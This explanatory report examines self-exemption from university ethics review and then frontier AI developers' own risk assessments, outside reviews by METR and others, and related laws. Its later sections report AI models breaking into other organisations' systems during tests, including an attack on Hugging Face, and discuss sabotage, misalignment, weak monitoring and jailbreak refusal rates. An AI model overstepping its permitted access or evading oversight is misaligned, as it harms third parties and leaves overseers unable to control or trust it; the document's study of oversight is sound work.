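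Iowa State University has tried to catch such errors. Its online form also has only closed questions, but researchers must then submit a written description of the study, according to the university's *IRB Exempt Review Wizard* (2024). The university certifies the study as exempt as soon as it receives the description, but revokes the exemption if the description contradicts the form answers. It planned to scale back or end this check once it had confirmed that the form worked. Studies with outside funding can't use the form, so many of the university's larger projects still go through the ordinary process.

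### The decision tool that the government dropped

In 2015 the government proposed an official online tool for deciding whether a study was exempt. If an investigator entered accurate information, the university would be protected from blame for relying on the tool's answer, a protection called a "safe harbor". Universities could choose whether to use the tool and who could use it.

The proposal would also have tightened some rules. Universities would have had to record every exemption, and the government expected that investigators would not be allowed to exempt their own studies without the tool. If a university did not use the tool, someone who knew the exemption categories would have had to decide whether a study was exempt.

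The government explained in the Federal Register (2017) why it left the tool out of the revised rule. About 280 comments addressed the proposal, and they were split about evenly. A large majority of commenters felt unable to judge a tool they hadn't seen, and many of its supporters wanted to see it before committing. Others asked the government to test it first.

Supporters mainly hoped for faster decisions, and some complained that their IRBs took a long time to confirm exemptions. Opponents objected that investigators would have a conflict of interest, and some expected them to enter misleading answers to "game the system". Others replied that a researcher could already mislead an IRB in an ordinary application. Some commenters thought even experienced IRB staff would have trouble applying the exemption categories because the distinctions were so subtle. Several doubted that the safe harbor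 would protect a university if a participant sued.

The government agreed that it was hard to comment on an unseen tool and promised to keep exploring the idea. But it dropped both the tool and the stricter rules. The final rule does not require anyone to document an exemption, and universities may still let investigators exempt their own studies without any tool. Without a federal record, it is also harder to find out how many of their own studies researchers exempt, or how often they are wrong.

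The revised rule also expanded the kinds of research that could be exempt. Tsan concluded that the revision as a whole had made low-risk studies less burdensome for researchers but appeared to weaken the protection of participants. Self-exemption cannot account for much of this change, because universities could already permit it under the old rule.

### How often researchers and IRBs agree

A test of such a tool was already under way when the government made its decision. The Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of 10 federal agencies and 154 institutions that receive federal money, ran a pilot from 2014 to 2017. Investigators at 10 volunteer universities answered an automated questionnaire, or "wizard", about 542 studies. The aim was to compare the wizard's result with an IRB staff member's decision, according to Temple University's *IRB Wizard*. The developers report the results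 in the Association for Psychological Science's *Using an Automated Wizard to Process Minimal-Risk Research*.

| Result | Studies |
|---|---|
| Flagged for vulnerable participants, conflicting relationships or similar concerns | About 160 |
| Flagged because the investigator seemed to misunderstand "research" or "human subjects" | 120 |
| Fully processed, and the IRB agreed with the result | About 214 |
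| Fully processed, and the IRB disagreed | About 50 |

The form gave a final answer for only about half of the studies, and the IRB agreed with 81% of those answers. Investigators took less than 15 minutes on average to complete it.

The developers argue that agreement might have been as high as 94%. They discount at least 10 disagreements in which the university applied stricter standards than the federal ones, and up to 23 in which investigators misunderstood the exemption categories. The first adjustment is reasonable if the aim is to follow federal rules, but the second is not, because such misunderstandings are one of the main risks of letting investigators decide whether their own studies are exempt. With only the first adjustment, agreement rises to about 85%.

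Exempting a study that needed review is the more serious error, but the developers do not report how many of the disagreements were of this kind. They do report that the form was too lenient about sensitive information, such as drug use or crime, when researchers were collecting data that could identify people. The drivers' survey is one such study. If the IRBs were right about the federal rules whenever they disagreed with the form, and 10 of the disagreements came from stricter local standards, the form wrongly exempted at most 40 of the 264 studies, or 15%. The true figure is probably lower, since some of the errors may have sent exempt studies to the board unnecessarily.

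The IRBs may also have been wrong in some cases. If two reviewers each classify 90% of studies correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them. So the pilot's 81% is about what we would expect if the form and the IRB staff were equally reliable. But some agreement happens by chance. If the form and the IRBs had each called 85% of the studies exempt, they would have agreed on about three quarters of them even if their decisions were unrelated. The pilot would be more informative if the developers had reported how many studies each side called exempt, and if a second IRB had classified the same studies.

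The developers have since made the form more cautious. Investigators now start with the questions that can disqualify a study from exemption, and anyone collecting identifiable information on topics such as drug use, mental illness or immigration status must go to the IRB. They began a second comparison with human reviewers to test the new version.

Hospitals have a related problem with quality improvement projects, which are meant to improve their own services and may not count as research. *Modernizing the Institutional Review Board Process for Implementation Science*, a review of such barriers, warns that an IRB may still disagree when a checklist classifies a project as quality improvement. The checklists also differ between institutions, so a project that needs no IRB application at one hospital might need one at another.

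Audits of self-exempted studies would be more useful than further pilots, because they would show what researchers do when their answer decides whether a study is reviewed. Irvine's monitoring and Iowa State's written descriptions could both be used to calculate an error rate, but neither university's guidance includes results.

### Do researchers change their studies to qualify?

The exemption rules give researchers a reason to change their designs. A researcher may avoid a review by no longer recording names, dropping a question about crime, or surveying adults instead of teenagers. Some of these changes protect participants, but others only steer researchers away from subjects that need study, such as drug use among exhausted drivers.

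The pilot could not detect such changes, because it compared two classifications of the same study. If the sociologist had removed the email addresses before opening the form, the pilot would have recorded a correct exemption and no change. The university procedures described above don't provide figures on redesigned studies either.

The forms could supply some evidence. The developers of the pilot's tool say that IRBs can use it to track self-reviewed studies. If a university also kept unfinished forms, it could count the researchers who first answered that participants were identifiable and later submitted a form saying they were not. Staff would then have to check the studies' questionnaires, because a researcher can change an answer on the form without changing the study.

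There is some evidence that self-certification reduces the number of projects that reach an institutional review board (IRB). One institution introduced a self-certification form for quality-improvement projects in 2013, and *Self Certification Tool Formalizes Process to Decide Between QI and Research* reports a "stunning drop" in formal IRB submissions. The drop probably saved a lot of unnecessary work, but it does not show that project leaders classified their projects correctly or changed any of them.

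Researchers who exempt themselves may also miss advice that would have changed their plans. In *Changes to Common Rule Would Change Exemptions*, Stockdale, who advises researchers on such questions, reports discussing consent and ethical principles even with people whose studies are exempt. Stockdale feared that with an online tool, "They'll go off to a website, say, 'I'm exempt,' and then go away." A large research organisation made a similar point in its comments to the government on the 2015 proposal. Such advice could matter more than the classification, because a sociologist might learn, for instance, how to link two surveys without storing email addresses.

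### What a committee adds

Some ethics committees request changes to nearly every study. *Is Your Ethics Committee Efficient?* covers the committee of a tropical medicine faculty in Thailand from 2010 to 2013. The committee approved 85% of clinical studies and 98% of non-clinical ones with requests for revisions, and rejected 2% and 1%, respectively. It commented on methodology in over 90% of clinical studies and 80% of non-clinical ones.

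It also raised confidentiality or privacy in 41% of the non-clinical studies. These are the problems most likely to arise in a survey, and a researcher who self-exempts might overlook them. But the figures come from studies that were not exempt, and a committee would probably find less to correct in simpler ones. A comment may also lead only to a clearer explanation in the application.

Some reviews do not change the research. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* followed one standard protocol at 14 American hospitals. Thirteen arranged their own review and one accepted another board's approval. All 14 approved the study with no changes to the protocol or the consent form. The first review may still have been worthwhile in case there was a problem.

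Boards also differ in how strict they are. Inconsistent decisions are a common complaint in the research that Nicholls and colleagues reviewed, and 27 of the 92 survey papers they found covered variation. Some of the inconsistency is deliberate policy. Irvine and Merced, for example, would treat the same anonymous survey differently. If one board requires a change and another does not, that alone does not show whether the first was overcautious or the second careless.

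Investigators would need to know what happened to participants to settle that, and few have studied this. Of the 198 studies in the 2015 review, 147 assessed administrative processes, such as how long a decision took, while only seven studied research participants. Sixteen discussed the quality or effectiveness of IRB decisions, but none defined those terms measurably. One team that developed a self-assessment tool for committees wrote that there are "no gold standards for determining effectiveness" and measured things like whether a committee had a policy on conflicts of interest.

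Serious harm in low-risk research is probably rare, which makes the benefit of review hard to measure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two in every 1,000 exempt studies seriously harm somebody and that IRB review would halve this rate. Investigators would need to follow about 23,500 studies with review and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could detect a similar reduction in breaches of confidentiality or faulty consent forms with far fewer studies if these problems are more common.

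The main arguments for self-exemption are therefore that it is fast and that the studies it covers are low-risk. The errors in the pilot are the reason to have someone else confirm the exemption, since a member of staff might catch such errors without sending every study to a full board. Even a 15% error rate might do little damage for studies of taste in breakfast cereals, but one wrong answer about the drivers' survey could put 400 people at risk of losing their jobs.

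### Long-range effects

Even institutional review boards (IRBs) that work well are a poor check on misuse, because the Common Rule limits the harms they may consider. It says that when IRBs weigh a study's risks, they should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, such as effects on public policy.

An IRB can ask how a sociologist studying delivery drivers will protect the participants' email addresses, which a thief could use against them. It should not count the risk that a delivery company will use the published results to work out how little rest its drivers will tolerate, even though this misuse could harm thousands of drivers who never took part. The sociologist can remove every name and qualify for exemption without making that misuse any less likely. Stanford's ethics review and biology's dual-use screening cover some of the harms that IRBs leave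 out.

The pilot's results provide little direct evidence about whether researchers can judge misuse, and they may make self-assessment look easier than it is. Investigators had to answer mostly factual questions about their own plans, such as whether they would record names, and many still struggled with the basic definitions. To assess misuse, they would also have to predict what strangers might do with their results.

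## Risk assessments written by frontier AI developers

Companies that train the most capable AI models have to predict what strangers might do with them, a kind of prediction that American IRBs leave aside. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do this under safety frameworks, which are published policies that tie levels of model capability to required safeguards. Anthropic's latest assessment is 186 pages long, far longer than any NeurIPS impact statement. Outside specialists have begun to check some of these assessments, but they have focused mainly on misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions, and less on misuse by people.

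### How a safety framework works

A developer first sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or attack a computer network. OpenAI rates cyber capabilities as "High" or "Critical", according to SiliconANGLE. A model reaches the Critical level, according to OODA Loop, if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and write working attacks on them without help, or if it can plan and carry out a complete attack on a difficult target given only a broad goal.

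Staff then test new models against the thresholds. If the results cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, the developer may treat it as crossed. OpenAI wrote that it could not "rule out critical cyber capabilities" in its model GPT-6 Astra, and in another statement that it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold. No earlier OpenAI model had received that rating.

A Critical rating requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, and set stricter limits for accounts it considers risky. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that used tricks to get around the refusals, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

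If each trick had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried 20 tricks would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915²⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI monitors risky accounts across conversations, which should help it catch people who keep trying. The refusal rate alone therefore cannot show whether the safeguards are sufficient.

A risk report is a developer's own written argument about how dangerous its models are and why its safeguards are enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers misalignment, the automation of research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic makes eight main claims about misalignment, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, and that it has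 considered the relevant threats thoroughly enough. The last claim is especially important because even a careful argument about the listed threats doesn't help with any that were missed.

Developers can also change their thresholds. Between its February and August reports, Anthropic updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Developers have good reasons to make such changes, since early thresholds were partly guesses about models that did not exist yet. But this means a developer can revise the standard by which it judges its own product, whereas a researcher who submits a paper to NeurIPS cannot rewrite the checklist.

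### Who writes the assessments and who can overrule them

The developers' own employees write the assessments. Anthropic's first attempt, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), had four main authors, and two other researchers reviewed it internally. Anthropic's policy has left the final decision to the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can elect most of the directors.

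Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who decide. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees those decisions and can halt a release. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework requires an internal governance body to accept the safety case before a model that has reached a critical capability level goes on general release. All three bodies belong to the organisations whose models they oversee, including OpenAI's committee, which has the clearest power to overrule management.

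Critics doubt that a bad assessment would force a developer to act. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the AI newsletter writer Mowshowitz reports the safety advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that the third version of Anthropic's policy dropped its commitment to slow down or stop, on its own if necessary, when it could not give enough assurance about risk. Calvin also objected that Anthropic's separate "frontier compliance framework" had no binding rules on models used inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended both changes as necessary for flexibility.

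### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, made some of this voluntary practice mandatory. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also report to the state, in summary form, on their assessments of risk from using models internally. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it does not require anyone outside the company to check the assessments. Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger law.

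New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, so large developers will have to publish and follow a framework in New York too. They will also have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. Like California's law, the act does not require an independent audit.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate their models and to assess and reduce the risks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also evaluate models itself and, if necessary, restrict them or have them withdrawn.

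Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office their framework and a report on each model. They must also have independent evaluators test the model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they have searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. The evaluators need not check the developer's whole argument, but the AI Office can read that argument and act on it. The European system is therefore the only one of the three that amounts to institutional review.

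The state rules may not last. Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill in Congress that, according to Mowshowitz, would have overridden significant parts of state law. Amodei later agreed that the company could have handled it better.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has done the most detailed outside reviews of any developer's risk reports. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2025), its first, covered a pilot report in which Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its models as "very low". METR has since reviewed parts of three more reports, and Anthropic gave it material that the public versions left out.

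Anthropic concluded in its February 2026 report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but thought that Anthropic had not adequately supported it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model, which METR considered too small and too coarse to be much evidence of the overall level of risk. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report's evidence. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests.

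METR reviewed both the original text and a revision that it expected Anthropic to publish. In March, it had also reviewed two versions of a report on sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6, one dated February 11 and another that it received on March 3 (METR, 2026). Outside review thus seems to have changed the wording of the reports, much as the ethics reviewers at NeurIPS mostly obtained changes to papers' text.

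The most detailed criticism is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026), which examined the August report for METR. Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". The reviewers' best guess was that "low" was right for the models of July 2026, mainly because those models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or on its training of the models to behave well. If they are right, the case for a "low" rating will weaken as models become more capable, even if the safeguards stay as good as they are.

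The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. If the methods often miss a high risk, a "low" rating is weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and that the methods produce a "low" rating 95% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is high. A "low" rating then reduces the chance of a high risk only from 10% to 7.6%. If the methods missed a high risk 10% of the time, the same rating would reduce that chance to 1.2%.

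Examples that Anthropic left out of the public report also led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic commented. Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, so they could not check its claims against the company's own data.

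METR got much more access for its work on automated AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), published in November, it again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but it thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Readers cannot easily check that judgment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the fuller analysis, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a legitimate concern, since a detailed account of how a company speeds up its research could help its rivals do the same. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial advantage, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the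 missing text was dangerous and how much was only commercially valuable. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and it listed the important evidence it could not discuss.

In all of its 2026 reviews of research automation and misalignment, METR accepted Anthropic's low risk rating but criticized the argument for it. The reviews show that a developer with plenty of staff and strong reasons to be persuasive can publish a long assessment that specialists consider too weak to establish its conclusion. This does not mean that Anthropic has hidden a large danger.

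### Outside checks on misuse

Misuse has received less of this scrutiny, although Bowman and colleagues wrote in 2025 that misuse by people was the main reason Anthropic's policy had come into force so far. The reviews that METR lists up to November 2026 cover sabotage, misalignment and automated research in Anthropic's reports, but not the section on chemical and biological weapons. Independent writers have read that section, but they see only the public version. Mowshowitz, for example, discusses it along with the rest of the August report in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

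*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the site ai.rud.is, points out that even the public version of Anthropic's report disclosed an eleven-month gap in the company's classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and it retroactively gave a less favourable rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, though still no worse than "low". The disclosure is evidence that self-assessment can be candid. It also shows that even a carefully reasoned risk report can be wrong if a safeguard is not working as the developer believes. An outsider could not find such a gap by reading the report alone, but might find it by inspecting the running system.

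A detailed public review of the weapons section would be hard to arrange because reviewers would need to understand both biology and AI, and details about how the screening works could help people evade it. Confidential review by a government body would avoid that risk, but the public would have to trust the reviewers' summary.

Outsiders have examined cyberattacks more thoroughly, because they can test a model against simulated or real systems. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.5. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the model was among the strongest the institute had tested on cyber tasks, and the second to complete one of the institute's multi-step simulated attacks from start to finish. The institute had earlier evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and thought the results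 suggested that recent gains were not limited to one family of models.

OpenAI first gave a Critical rating to Astra, a later model than GPT-5.5, so the GPT-5.5 result cannot confirm that rating. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular tests Astra itself, comparing it with GPT-5.6 Sol on challenges that involve finding new flaws in real software and hardware.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
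|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

OpenAI chose the higher rating, though it could have defended a lower one by pointing to the elite challenges. This counts in its favour, although a reputation for powerful models can also attract customers.

Capability tests like these cover only half of a misuse assessment, because they measure how much damage a model could do but not how well OpenAI's refusals and monitoring would stop a customer from doing it. OpenAI's 91.5% figure is about those safeguards, but it comes from the company itself. Irregular's results and OpenAI's own rating both show a sharp rise in what the model can do, so this case doesn't show that outside testing catches understatement. Showing that would require a case in which a developer rated a model too low and an outsider corrected it.

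### Embedded assessors and redaction rights

Until 2026, outsiders mostly tested finished models shortly before release, often on restrictive terms. METR (2026) disclosed that it had evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post.

Testing only the final model misses some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites an incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so tests of the final model could not have caught it. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need the same access as employees.

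Amodei promised this kind of access in September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon did the same. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff employee-like access. OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The published terms of three of these arrangements differ considerably.

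| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six weeks | Six people for four months |
| Access | Employee-like | A few models, selected tests and records | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff |
| What the developer may redact | Narrow categories of information | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
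| What assessors may not publish | No general veto | Results about internal-only models | Information from staff that OpenAI has not confirmed and Apollo cannot establish independently |

In all three arrangements, assessors may say publicly if redactions affected their conclusions, and OpenAI may ask them to delay publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* adds that OpenAI must approve the staff who take part and any request for more access. Transluce will publish a list of its requests and whether OpenAI agreed to them. It accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. It will also give an unredacted report to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which could therefore act on findings that the public never sees.

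Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the limits on its conclusions as an essential part of the agreement. The rule about publishing what staff say is still awkward. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system failed for a week. Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or the records showed it. Otherwise, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, and explain how that limited its conclusions.

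*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Goodfire's work may improve the models, but it is closer to consulting than to public scrutiny.

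Transluce said its access was not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. Von Arx considered those conversations important because employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance.

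OpenAI's first assessments concern alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. They may reveal weaknesses that also matter for misuse, such as poor monitoring, but none of the four groups mainly checks whether customers can misuse a released model.

### Should developers assess their own models?

Developers know things that outsiders could not learn from a finished model, such as what went into its training and how it has behaved inside the company. They can also see the customer conversations in which misuse would first appear. Amodei says Anthropic has found and blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons. If outsiders wrote the whole assessment, they would still depend on the company for most of the facts.

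The developer also has an advantage in speed. Anthropic published its August report about a month after the July date that METR used for the models. METR's reviews of the report appeared in October and November, and by then METR had done pre-release testing on a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. An assessment that appears after the next model can correct the record but may be too late to affect the model it covers.

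AI developers have a much stronger conflict of interest than researchers submitting to a conference. A low risk rating makes it easier for a company to sell a product it has spent enormous sums on, and the same company chooses the tests, writes the argument and decides what to publish. Anthropic's willingness to raise its own risk rating and OpenAI's choice of "Critical" show that developers do not always choose the most convenient rating. But the companies disclosed these ratings themselves, and an outsider would have trouble finding cases in which a company withheld bad news.

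In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI wrote that outside assessments help to validate its safety claims and protect against blind spots. Amodei likewise said it would be wrong if large AI companies did not face harsh criticism almost every day. He defends having a safety-minded company at the front of the field on the grounds that it can raise standards for everyone, but this argument does not settle who should check that company's work.

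A different objection is that nobody, inside or outside the companies, knows how to do these assessments well. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies also rarely make standardised claims that an auditor could verify or refute. An auditor would therefore have to replace the company's opaque judgment with another, so Cotra wants the evidence made public. The argument applies better to misalignment than to cyberattacks, because the British institute could simulate an attack and see whether a model completed it. If Cotra is right, heavy redaction also does more harm, because other researchers cannot develop better methods from evidence they never see.

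Risk assessments can be published without heavy redaction. METR's pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, withheld no information important to its conclusions without saying so. Light redaction was much harder for the November assessment of Anthropic's research, because the evidence about danger was also evidence about how to build better models faster.

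Some critics do not accept METR as an independent check. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job. METR has since gained the six places at Anthropic, and in August it reported about $71 million in new funding commitments, so its size may be easier to fix than its ties to the companies.

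METR's lack of authority is harder to fix. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors represent a regulator that can penalise the bank, and the bank cannot send them away. METR can publish an unwelcome finding, which may embarrass Anthropic into responding. But METR cannot stop a release, and Gyges points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has granted.

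## What developers' assessments have changed in training and release

Between May 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced at least nine decisions to restrict a model, add safeguards or slow development because of risks they had assessed themselves. All nine went beyond a wording change, which for a developer would mean only editing a risk report. Most were release changes, which limited who could use a finished model or what they could get from it. Three involved a research change, which altered how or when the company developed a model.

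| Date | Decision | Main concern | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards | Misuse for weapons, theft of the model | Release |
| July 2025 | OpenAI adds safeguards to ChatGPT agent | Misuse for biological and chemical weapons | Release |
| April 2026 | Anthropic offers Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners first | Misuse for cyberattacks | Release |
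| August 2026 | OpenAI pauses some work on Astra and delays its release | Cyberattacks by users or by the model itself | Research and release |
| September 2026 | OpenAI limits Astra's most advanced cyber features to a few testers | Misuse for cyberattacks | Release |
| By November 2026 | Anthropic pauses general release of new frontier models | Misuse | Release |
| By November 2026 | Anthropic limits its own staff's use of one model | Weak monitoring and controls | Release |
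| November 2026 | Anthropic delays its next big training run by at least six weeks | Security and alignment | Research |
| November 2026 | Anthropic will wait 14 days before using new models to improve later ones | Runaway self-improvement | Research |

The companies chose to announce these decisions, so the table cannot show how often an assessment changed nothing. When a company worried about misuse by customers, it usually acted on the release. A developer can stop a dangerous customer by refusing access, so it has less reason to change the training. Anthropic made the two decisions that affected only research for other reasons. It delayed the training run to improve security and alignment, and adopted the 14-day wait as a step towards preventing runaway self-improvement. Refusing access does not protect against a thief who copies the model or a model that breaks out of a test.

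### Safeguards before the evidence was complete

In 2025, Anthropic's policy required stronger protections if a model reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic decided that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need them, but it expected that later models might and began preparing, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). It released Claude Opus 4 with the protections that May, though it still did not know whether the model required them.

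According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections*, the company began using classifiers that read users' prompts and the model's answers in real time and block a narrow class of information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also adopted more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. One limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights, so a thief would need longer to copy them and would be easier to catch.

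Anthropic designed the safeguards to stop attackers from repeatedly extracting long, detailed help with a weapon. It did not try to stop users from getting single facts that are easy to find elsewhere, or to block every trick that works on one question. It reported that the classifiers added only moderate computing costs.

The two Claude models are some of the best evidence that a developer's assessment can affect a release. Anthropic applied the same policy to both, reached different conclusions and released them with different protections. The assessment of the first model also came early enough for Anthropic to build the classifiers for the second. NeurIPS authors did not have that time because they wrote about harm at the end of a project.

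OpenAI took a similar step two months later with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code for its user. The company acknowledged in the *ChatGPT agent system card* that it had no "definitive evidence" that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It still treated the system as "High" capability in biology and chemistry and activated the safeguards required for that rating. It later did the same for gpt-5-thinking, according to the *GPT-5* system card.

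*ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* reports that the agent performed about as well on OpenAI's tests of dangerous capabilities as earlier models such as o3, so higher scores alone don't explain its rating. OpenAI may have become more cautious, or it may have thought that the agent's tools made it more dangerous than its scores indicated. Either way, two models with similar scores got different safeguards, so the choice of safeguards depended heavily on the judgment of OpenAI's staff.

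The same analysis points out that OpenAI was now arguing for the first time that a system was safe because of its safeguards. Previously, it could argue that its models were not capable enough to be very dangerous. The new argument fails if the safeguards fail. Anthropic later discovered an eleven-month gap in its own classifiers, which shows that a developer can be wrong for a long time about whether its safeguards work.

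### Astra and the incidents of summer 2026

Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Mythos Preview and also restricted access to it. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) lists the model's release to selected partners among the measures that Anthropic and OpenAI have taken while continuing to develop stronger models. OpenAI faced a similar problem with Astra that August, and this time the assessment also affected work inside the company.

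OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, said that tests over the previous few days had shown large advances, and that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out critical capabilities. OpenAI paused only the internal work on its Astra model that did not yet meet its new security requirements. Sam Altman still wanted to make the model generally available and hoped the delay would be "not too long", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026). On September 1, OpenAI said it would release Astra soon. Only a small group of testers would get its most advanced cyber features, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

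Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that the Astra delay may have been the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. OpenAI distinguished attacks by malicious users from harmful actions that the model might take without being asked. It slowed internal work because, it noted, the second danger also exists during development.

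It is hard to credit the assessment alone, because OpenAI had just had a serious accident. In the two weeks before the announcement, OpenAI and Anthropic had both admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. One of OpenAI's victims was Hugging Face, and after that attack OpenAI had committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. These events would have made an assessment that warned of autonomous cyberattacks difficult to ignore.

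At Anthropic, the incidents clearly came before the changes. The company disclosed three of the incidents in July, then paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier parts of their reinforcement learning. Mills and Sabin report that Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work. Most of the training had resumed by September 1.

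Anthropic had previously argued that there would be no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its own safety rules. So the research change came from an actual failure, not from Anthropic's assessments. The computer scientists Do and colleagues interviewed had behaved similarly, rarely looking for harms in advance but often changing course after something went wrong.

### Anthropic's announcements in November 2026

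Amodei announced several further restrictions on November 30. The one most directly related to misuse was a pause in the general release of new frontier models. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as explaining that the company's misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. The pause has no fixed length and will last until the classifiers improve. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also describes it as a pause on new advanced models in general.

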